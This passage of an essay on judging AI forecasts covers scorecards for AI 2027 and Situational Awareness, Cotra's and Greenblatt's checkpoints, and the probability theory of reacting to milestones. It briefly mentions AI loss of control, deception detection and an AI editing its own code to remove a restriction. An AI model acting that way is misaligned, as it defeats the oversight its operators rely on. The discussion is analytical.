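In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may have come from the team dropping old predictions from the list, including those for the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in so low. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier in response, but he gave far more weight to three other methods, which all produced similar dates.

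The same update recorded some clear misses. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritises computing power in mid-2026, but neither seemed to have happened. OpenBrain's security can withstand organised criminals and insiders, but the team thought Anthropic and OpenAI did not yet meet that standard. The largest error was about how many people would name AI as an important issue. The scenario was close on China's best models, which it put about six months behind, while the measured gap was about seven months.

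Lifland and colleagues then calculated that, if METR's November report on Anthropic was right, the 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress put the world five months *ahead* of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario has a speed-up of 1.9 by the end of 2026, but that figure covers only software research. Overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI was not yet speeding up. Cotra estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would require software improvements to come perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, so a 1.7-fold speed-up overall is more advanced than a 1.9-fold speed-up in software research.

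Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*. The calculations behind the authors' new forecast give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

In February, the speed-up of research was the measure on which the scenario had done worst, but nine months later it was the authors' main reason for shortening their timelines. Anyone who relied on the 65% figure alone would have missed this development. The speed-up is also among the hardest measures to observe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

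### The AI Digest survey

A forecaster can answer separate questions, each with its own outcome, instead of tying many predictions to one story as a scenario does. AI Digest collected such answers around the end of 2024, asking people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
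|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
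| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts look very good, although some people answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, when the FrontierMath score had already jumped to 24%. Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8 times.

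The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could invent a truly new threat, but OpenAI's rule also counted substantial help to people with basic training, and its models reached that standard. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be graded because OpenAI removed the category.

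These people differed from the general public. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Those who expected the machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate in their predictions about 2025 than those who expected them later, but the difference could be due to chance.

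A record of short-term predictions is evidence about a long-term forecast only if people with other long-term forecasts would have predicted something different. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil, for example, could expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. A correct benchmark forecast would then barely favor either view (a likelihood ratio near 1).

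### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra came third in that survey, but she reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and had predicted $17 billion of revenue. In January 2026 she wrote new predictions for the end of the year. In each of five fields, she chose one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by then and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She graded these predictions in Planned Obsolescence (2026) on 13 August.

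| Field | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Very close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
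| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal from scratch | Done "in spirit" |

Several of these grades needed judgement. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but readers told Cotra that the agents could not explain the results well enough to write the papers. She counted the task as done in spirit because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. For the visual novel, she found games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. She suspected that people had done more than write one paragraph of instructions, but decided that a good agent could probably meet her standard.

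She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her counts alone don't establish this. If AI's chance of first managing each task was constant from week to week, and about 60% of the forecast period had passed by mid-August, she should have expected it to manage 3.1 of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones by then. She counted about three and one. The case for faster progress is stronger if she expected most of the successes late in the year, when models would be more capable. Her numerical forecasts also support it. In January, METR's estimate of the length of software task that AI completes half the time was just under five hours, and her median forecast for December was 24 hours. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too low.

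Her January post also gave probabilities for extreme events by the end of 2026:

- 10% that AI could almost fully automate AI research
- 5% that an AI would outdo the leading expert in every field
- 2.5% that AI systems could survive and multiply without people
- 0.5% that humanity would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems

In August she wrote that she would not necessarily raise these probabilities just because the easier milestones had come early. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. People she respected had also told her in January that her probabilities were somewhat too high.

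Caution is also needed because a dated prediction has less time left to come true as the year goes on. If a 10% chance of an event is spread evenly over a year and 60% of the year passes without it, the chance that it happens in the rest of the year is about 4%. A forecaster who still says 10% in August has therefore more than doubled her estimate for the remaining months.

Cotra doesn't appear to have regraded the ten tasks by early December, and the deadline is 31 December. Her post about METR's report in November called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, but it dealt with the speed of research, not the tasks. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the mathematics task either, since a mathematician worked on the proof with the model.

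### Checkpoints for Anthropic's prediction

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. The company had published few predictions about what would happen before then, so in late 2025 Greenblatt wrote some to fit its timeline in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He worked backwards from March 2027, compressing the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its original duration.

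| Date | What Anthropic's view seemed to require |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do all research engineering |
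| February 2027 | AI can do all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the entry for March. Unusually, he also said how each outcome would change his forecast. If the June checkpoint came true, he would put the chance of full automation of AI research before May 2027 at 20% and the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 15%. His median for powerful AI would then be the start of 2031. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his forecast slightly later.

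If AI progress fell between his forecast and Anthropic's, Greenblatt would shorten his timelines, because AI would have beaten his forecast, and he thought Anthropic should lengthen its own. He had picked a question on which the two sides expected different things within months. The adversarial collaboration on extinction risk had rarely found such questions.

Estimates of what had happened by mid-2026 differ. In an Anthropic staff survey from April, the average estimate was that AI made coding 4 times as fast, which is beyond the June checkpoint. Kokotajlo's estimate for August was 2 times. Greenblatt's was 1.7 times for all AI research work, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. By the last two estimates, the world was between the two paths, as he had thought possible.

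Greenblatt has since admitted that he underestimated how long a task AI can handle when the results are easy and cheap to check. He had expected about four times METR's figures, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the factor at around 20. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

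The main prediction remains open. Greenblatt would call it clearly false only if AI obviously could not automate AI research, other scientific work or most remote office jobs by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark seems to have favoured a later date than the company did. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he previously favoured 2028 but now thinks fully self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027.

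### A scorecard for Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. A mid-2026 scorecard covers eight of his claims. It rates three as on track: models outpacing college graduates at knowledge work, the growth of effective computing power, and enormous investment. It rates two as open, one about AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 and the other about a US government project to build AGI. It rates two more, on an intelligence explosion and superintelligence, as too early to grade.

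The eighth claim was that freely available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. The scorecard marks this as wrong because the best open models were only about three to six months behind. The claim would return to unresolved if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

A rule like this binds the grader as a dated prediction binds the forecaster, but it can't remove every dispute. Aschenbrenner might have meant only that the very best models would stay secret, which has happened. The scorecard uses a broader reading because his policy proposals depend on that reading. The reversal rule also covers only the verdict, so readers still have to decide how much a wrong claim about open models should change the probability of AGI by 2027.

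### Who grades, and what they can grade

Most of these forecasters graded themselves, though not always generously. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose 65% when they could have defended 84%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that his own forecasts from March 2025 had underestimated the pace of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated it even more, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. But forecasters who grade themselves decide which claims count, how to weight them and how to treat ambiguous results. Publishing the full list of predictions and results, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did, lets others recalculate the score.

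Using AI as a second judge is an imperfect remedy. Cotra had help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable thought an AI had probably organised a birthday party without anyone reporting it, while Sol thought no AI had done so yet, and Cotra had to choose between them.

Long lists also contain less evidence than they seem to. Epoch AI suspects that a single underlying ability drives the scores on all five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. If n measures are equally noisy and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as that of

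n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent measures. With 15 measures and a correlation of 0.5, this is fewer than two. Nobody has calculated the correlation for the predictions in *AI 2027*, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, so they probably rise and fall together.

The bias that Cotra described is harder to correct. A good question needs a clear test of success, and companies can use clear tests to train their models. Greenblatt's factor of 20 shows how large the effect can be. But he thinks that on ordinary tasks inside AI companies, models manage only a half or a third of the length that METR measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a much larger gap. It estimates that AI completes tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, and that the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high. Part of that difference arises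 because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the work can be up to ten times faster.

The clear tests are also becoming less useful. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Cotra allowed for this in January, when she gave a 20% chance that by December AI would handle tasks too long for METR to measure accurately. A forecaster can keep her predictions gradable by adding some tasks that have no automatic test and naming in advance who will judge them. The wedding on Cotra's list is one such task. It takes months of dealing with caterers, photographers and guests, and of her ten tasks she considered it the furthest from done.

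## Why real futures differ from imagined ones

Clear rules can settle whether a predicted event has happened, but not what a forecaster should believe afterwards. When she predicts her reaction, she has only a short description of the event, such as "AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics". By the time the event happens, she also knows how the AI did it, who helped and what else changed that year, so her actual reaction can reasonably differ from the one she wrote down.

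### One milestone, several explanations

Suppose a forecaster expects an AI system to solve such a problem, and wants to say in advance how likely she will then think it that AGI is coming soon. She thinks it 70% likely that the solution will come from general reasoning, in which case she would give AGI soon a 60% chance. She thinks it 30% likely that it will come from narrow training on mathematics, in which case she would say 10%. Her stated reaction is therefore

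0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

The system then solves the problem, and it becomes clear that narrow training was responsible. She should now say 10%. That number was part of her calculation from the start, though someone who had seen only her 45% might accuse her of moving the goalposts. If she learns for certain which of the two explanations is right, she will never hold 45%, but it is still the right number for today's forecast because today she doesn't know which one that will be.

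She may also get only partial evidence. If what she reads about the system is twice as likely under narrow training as under general reasoning, her odds on general reasoning fall from 7:3 to 7:6, and her credence in AGI soon should be about 37%.

Now suppose the system found the key step in a forgotten paper that no living mathematician had read. She didn't consider this explanation, so she has no stated reaction to it. She could fall back on 45%, but that is an average over the two explanations she did consider, and she now knows both are false.

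### Where the difference comes from

The short description didn't mention that the training was narrow. Omitted details don't harm today's forecast if the forecaster has averaged over them in the right proportions, but she shouldn't stick to that average once she knows more.

Other things also change while she waits. Suppose she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and says that a certain milestone would raise her estimate to 25%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3. Before the milestone arrives, researchers become much better at detecting deception in AI systems, and this halves her odds from 1:9 to 1:18. The milestone then raises them to 1:6, or about 14%. Her view of the milestone hasn't changed, but her estimate is 11 points lower than the one she announced. If she had written down the likelihood ratio as well as the 25%, she could have seen at once that the gap came from her lower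 starting odds. The ratio still applies only if the milestone is equally strong evidence after the other changes.

Averaging doesn't help with possibilities that nobody listed, such as the forgotten paper, or with descriptions that turn out to have no clear meaning. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere reports that his fellow forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI". Questions about automation have a similar problem. A restaurant owner might design a new menu that machines can easily cook instead of automating the existing kitchen, just as portable music players gave people another way to listen to music without automating concert halls. A forecaster who has stated a reaction to "half of restaurant work is automated" may find that people can't agree whether it has happened, much as Erdil and Cotra disagreed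 about what it meant for an AI to do "all the work by itself".

### The principle of total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a person's degree of belief should rest on all the relevant evidence available to her, a rule he called the "Requirement of Total Evidence", according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. Bayesian updating depends on this rule. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that when a person learns E and moves to P(H | E), E has to include everything new that she has learned. A stated reaction to an event is a value of P(H | E) where E is only the fact that the event happened. She will almost never learn that fact and nothing else.

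A person's total evidence includes how they learned something. Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, shows this with a family picked at random from all families with two children. The chance that both children are boys is 1/4. You then learn that at least one is a boy.

| How you learned it | Chance of two boys |
|---|---|
| You asked whether there was at least one boy, and the answer was yes | 1/3 |
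| You met one of the children, picked at random, and he was a boy | 1/2 |
| Your informant mentions a girl whenever there is one, and mentioned a boy | 1 |

The textbook formula gives a 1/3 probability of two boys in every case if you condition only on "there is at least one boy". Hutchison instead conditions on *your having found out* that there is a boy, so the probability depends on how you found out.

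The same correction applies to news about AI. "The model passes a safety test" can describe events that differ in how strongly they suggest the model is safe. Suppose a safe model passes any given safety test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes half the time. If a company names one test in advance and its model passes, that result is 1.8 times as probable for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If the company quietly runs ten independent tests and announces a single pass, the announcement is almost no evidence of safety, because even a dangerous model would pass at least one of them 99.9% of the time.

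*Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010) traces this point to a 1985 article by the statistician Glenn Shafer. Shafer argued that a person can properly update on news only if she began with a *protocol*, a specification of what she might learn at each stage. Three yes-or-no observations made in order have eight possible histories, and there are 256 possible sets of those histories. Only 15 of these sets match what a person could know at some stage of making the observations one at a time, counting the start and the end. "AI solves the problem by 2030" is like one of the other sets. It covers a great many histories, and nobody will ever know only that one of them has occurred.

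Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, thinks that once people see they need a model of their entire learning process, they will also see that they often can't supply one. He concludes that updating rules are only one limited set of tools, and that people also need ways to weigh evidence they did not anticipate. He credits the mathematician Felix Hausdorff with distinguishing, in 1901, several ways a person's knowledge can change. She may learn which of the possibilities she had considered is true, discover that there were more possibilities than she had realised, or find that something she took for granted was false. A list of stated reactions prepares her only for learning which of the listed possibilities is true.

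### Possibilities nobody listed

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five dishes at a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. She then realizes her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive whatever the kitchen did.

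If her list has only the two kinds of kitchen, the evidence against the restaurant looks overwhelming, since five positive tests are 3.2 million times as probable in a careless kitchen. But even a careless kitchen would produce them only about once in 3,000 visits. If she had initially given contaminated strips a probability of 0.1% and divided the rest equally between the two kitchens, five positive tests would raise the probability of contaminated strips to 86%.

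If what happened was very improbable under every explanation a forecaster listed, she should suspect that she left one out before she adopts the reaction she planned for the best one.

Philosophers call "none of the above" the *catch-all hypothesis*. It yields no predictions. The inspector can say how probable five positive tests are if the kitchen is careless, but not if the truth is something she hasn't thought of. In 1970, Abner Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical probability. John Earman later considered the idea that each new theory's probability should be subtracted from the catch-all's, leaving the older theories' probabilities unchanged. He was dissatisfied with it, partly because later theories would get smaller and smaller shares.

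Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a rule for adding a new hypothesis that keeps the ratios between the old ones. If the forecaster in the mathematics example had given general reasoning 63%, narrow training 27% and the catch-all 10%, she could take a few points from the catch-all for the forgotten paper and leave the other two at 7 to 3. She would then ask how well each explanation fits what she has already seen. A Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the true one will normally converge on it as evidence accumulates. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule loses this guarantee, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of it.

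In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford argues that the truth has often been missing from scientists' lists of possible explanations throughout the history of science. As Votsis summarises it in a review, scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that were about as well confirmed as the theories they accepted. Stanford calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. It threatens any argument that rules out the known explanations until one is left. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* models this form of reasoning by giving a probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the known explanations is true.

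Sempere suspects that AI is a subject where the right hypothesis is likely to be missing from a forecaster's list. His main evidence is that observers in general, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed to foresee the rise of large language models, even though the institute had worked on the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone. The failure was serious but not universal. In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast that the public would be talking to chatbots, so a possibility that one forecaster misses may be on another's list.

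### Why detail both helps and misleads

Carlsmith argues that a person's feelings and judgement can't respond to a future imagined only vaguely. He pictured nuclear war as burning cities, but when he tried to picture AI risk as nanobots, he couldn't.

Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less probable. If a scenario has 20 details and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all 20 are right is 12%. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo calls the probability of *AI 2027* happening exactly as written "extremely small", though he expects events to resemble it broadly.

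People often feel that detail makes a story more probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations.

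| Event in 1983 | Average estimate without a cause | Average estimate with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of relations (with an invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (with a dramatic rise in prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people (with an earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The first two rows come from the forecasters and the third from students. All the averages are geometric means. In each case the longer description got the higher average, although it can't be more probable. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* invites readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details in that person's predictions.

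These results have a more charitable explanation. Someone who reads about an invasion of Poland may realise for the first time that relations could break down that way, and reasonably give a higher probability than someone who never thought of it. On this account, the people who saw the short version made the bigger mistake, because they overlooked a likely cause.

But that can't explain what happened when people saw both descriptions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a man, Mr. F., had been picked at random from a health survey. They asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second answer. When the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., the figure dropped to 29%. Much of the error therefore seems to come from the link between age and heart attacks. Tversky and Kahneman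 suggest that people find it easier to judge how probable an effect is given its cause than how probable the two are together, and that the first judgement raises the second.

Forecasters who state their reactions in advance are particularly at risk of overestimating vivid scenarios, because they have to estimate both how likely an event is and how they would react to it. A forecaster who has just decided that catastrophe would be 50% likely after some vivid chain of events may then overestimate the probability of the chain itself. She can reduce this risk by first estimating the event's probability from a short description, using trends and past cases, and only then writing detailed versions to find out how she would react. The probabilities of those versions have to add up to her first estimate.

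### Unpacking and imagining

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. In their *support theory*, the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support a person can find for a description. Splitting a description into cases usually brings more support to mind, even though the event is the same. In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes at 58% on average. Others gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, which add up to 73%.

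A person who breaks "AI catastrophe" into engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and a slow loss of control will tend to raise her estimate of its probability. The increase may correct an earlier oversight, but listing the ways things could go well would also raise her estimate of a good outcome. To compare the two fairly, she has to break both down in equal detail.

People assign too little probability to possibilities that are left off a list. In a study published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have raised the probability of "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but they raised it only to 14%. A forecaster who ends her list with "something else" will probably make the same error, and she doesn't have a complete diagram to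 compare her list with.

Imagining an outcome also changes how likely people think it is. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having easily pictured ones, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch the disease. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it.

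This evidence suggests that Carlsmith's difficulty in picturing nanobots could have made the danger seem less likely to him than his reasons justified. A good film about AI could make the danger seem more likely than a viewer's reasons justify. In both cases, the person's estimate shifts because of how easily they can picture the event, which has little to do with whether it will happen.

### What forecasters can do about it

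Kokotajlo hopes for a branching tree of scenarios by different authors, which would make it harder to mistake any one of them for a prediction of exactly what will happen. Other people can add possibilities that a team has missed. During war games that his team played while writing *AI 2027*, someone proposed using advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors, which Kokotajlo says the team hadn't been thinking about before. The players realised that two governments could use them to check a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day. A president could also use them to test officials' loyalty, and in the game this led to a coup and a countercoup.

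Getting good scenarios from outsiders has been harder. A contest drew about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo thought most were poor. He judged them largely on plausibility and marked one down because in it a speech by the Pope led to global governance. Plausibility is a reasonable criterion, but it favours scenarios close to what the judge already expects, so it may remove some of the surprises that a collection of scenarios is meant to supply.

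In tests reported in Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts who worked through many branching scenarios gave rival outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were affected most. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main way to assess probabilities. A successful plan makes a good story, even though the plan could fail in many ways that are each unlikely. Sempere warns that replacing forecasts with scenario planning could make matters worse, since scenario planning may depend even more on the assumption that planners know roughly what the future will look like.

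Reserving probability for unlisted explanations at least makes the uncertainty visible. If the forecaster in the mathematics example reserves 10% for explanations she hasn't thought of, the other 90% contributes 40.5 points to her stated reaction. The reserved part could add between zero and 10 points, so her reaction ranges from 40.5% to 50.5%. If she reserves 30%, the range is 31.5% to 61.5%. To decide how much to reserve, she could look back at 20 earlier developments in AI and count how many came about in a way she would not have listed. The car experiment suggests that an unaided guess will be too low, but it doesn't show that reserving probability makes AI forecasts more accurate.

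A simpler remedy for the gap between 45% and 10% is to write down the reaction to each mechanism as well as the average. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five yes-or-no details produce 32 versions of one event, so she should choose the one or two details that would change her mind most. Seven superforecasters did something similar when they gave McCaslin and colleagues a forecast for all 16 combinations of four events, but nobody can yet check those answers against their actual reactions. For unclear words, Sempere recommends asking several overlapping questions and combining them into an index. This costs more and bores forecasters, and he admits that an idea such as "disempowering humanity" would remain ambiguous.

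Frequent revision has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence is indirect. Sempere quotes Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. In the geopolitical tournaments that Tetlock later ran with Barbara Mellers and others, people who updated their forecasts often were more accurate. They may also have been more diligent in other ways, so this doesn't prove that updating often made them more accurate. But a forecaster who reviews her stated reactions every three months has to allow for only three months of other changes, and she can add new explanations to her list before the event happens. This helps much less if an unlisted explanation emerges on the same day as the event.

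## When it is right to change a reaction stated in advance

In the 1970s, some scientists who wrote about AI suggested that a computer that could beat people at chess would be truly intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but few people concluded that it was intelligent. It won mainly by searching through huge numbers of possible moves, a method that was little help with anything except chess.

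The scientists had assumed that playing chess well takes general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it doesn't, so they were right to drop their old standard. But a sceptic can say that the standard was mistaken after every achievement, and an enthusiast can say so after every disappointment, which lets both avoid ever changing their minds.

### Why the first achievements mislead

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, explained the chess result as adverse selection. People are unsure how much intelligence each task takes. The first tasks computers manage will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated, so when a computer succeeds at one, people learn more about the task than about AI.

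The effect can be large. Suppose a forecaster lists ten tasks that she thinks require general AI. She gives each one a 20% chance of having a shortcut, which narrow AI would find. General AI could do all ten.

| What AI has done | Chance of this without general AI | Likelihood ratio for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| One task she singled out in advance | 20% | 5 |
| At least one of the ten | 89% | 1.1 |
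| At least three of the ten | 32% | 3.1 |
| At least five of the ten | 3.3% | 30 |

She can reasonably discount the first success on her list, because she should have expected one of the ten tasks to have a shortcut. By the fifth success, she can't reasonably give that explanation. The table assumes that the shortcuts are independent, but one technique, such as training a large model on text, may supply several at once, so the evidence from five successes is weaker than a ratio of 30.

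Yudkowsky thought Go was different from chess because the methods behind DeepMind's AlphaGo looked fairly general to him, and he concluded that existing techniques would go further than he had expected. A commenter under the essay had listed an AI win at Go among the events that would happen shortly before the end. When AlphaGo won, the commenter became far more worried, though much less so than many others.

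### Waiting for a fire alarm

The essay's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

Yudkowsky thinks the students who were with others were more afraid of looking foolish than unsure about the fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He claimed that no event before AGI would serve as such an alarm for AI, because people could argue about every sign.

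*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems have since reached the gold-medal standard, but no such agreement emerged.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky called the warning sign named in advance, was a better candidate. In the post that Zvi quotes, Yudkowsky argued that people could no longer ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy. That is the difference between the first two rows of the table. But he doesn't say who had named this problem in advance or what they had said they would conclude from a proof, so readers can't compare those people's stated and actual reactions.

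His 2017 claim has held up in that people still disagree about what the evidence means. His expectation that people would feel able to call AGI ten years away only very near the end has held up less well, since many now openly say that it could arrive within a year or two. Either the end is near, or people lost their fear of looking foolish without needing an alarm.

A forecaster can react to evidence without waiting for general agreement. Another commenter, who helped run surveys of AI researchers, wondered about asking them what would personally convince them that AGI was near, and following up later. Yudkowsky argued that some researchers had already given their answers, and that these signs would come too late. They would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with current tools, or when their own work stopped feeling difficult. Even inventors may not foresee their own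 inventions. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and a few months later it was about 70%.

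Yudkowsky acknowledged that the panellist's prediction had not failed, but he cared more about the silence. Someone who can rule out AGI for decades should be able to rule out something much smaller for two years. The question also produces evidence that people can use without agreeing on an alarm. If a forecaster with long timelines gives some feat a 5% chance and one with short timelines gives it 50%, seeing it happen should multiply a listener's odds of short timelines over long ones by ten.

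### Achievements that stop looking impressive

Alexander (2024), in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, described how people responded to a long series of such feats. Several AI scientists had said that solving Winograd schemas would require true understanding. When one of OpenAI's GPT models solved them easily, the scientists suspected that the answers had been in its training data. AI went on to produce art, predict how proteins fold and prove new theorems in geometry, and people found a reason to discount each achievement. Alexander expected that an AI would eventually get a paper into a real journal without convincing anyone of anything.

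Alexander considered three explanations. People may have learned that intelligence is unexpectedly easy to imitate. They may be too proud to credit a machine with it. Or intelligence may always be made of parts that don't look intelligent, such as search and pattern matching, so that any ability seems like a trick once people understand it. He endorsed all three but leaned towards the last. He added that a single advance tends to look like a trick, but that many advances together make the doubters look unreasonable. The ten-task example gives one reason why both impressions can be right.

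If AI has imitated an ability without having it, a forecaster should react less than she planned. If she has changed her standard only out of pride, she should react as planned. And if intelligence always breaks down into dull parts, understanding how an AI works isn't a reason to dismiss it, since she might also understand how AGI works. She needs a more specific objection, such as that the method won't work on other tasks.

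Alexander saw the same pattern in behaviour that people once thought would frighten them, such as an AI editing its own code to remove a restriction. He couldn't say people were wrong to stay calm each time, but he thought this made it very hard to draw a red line.

### Patel's defence of moving the goalposts

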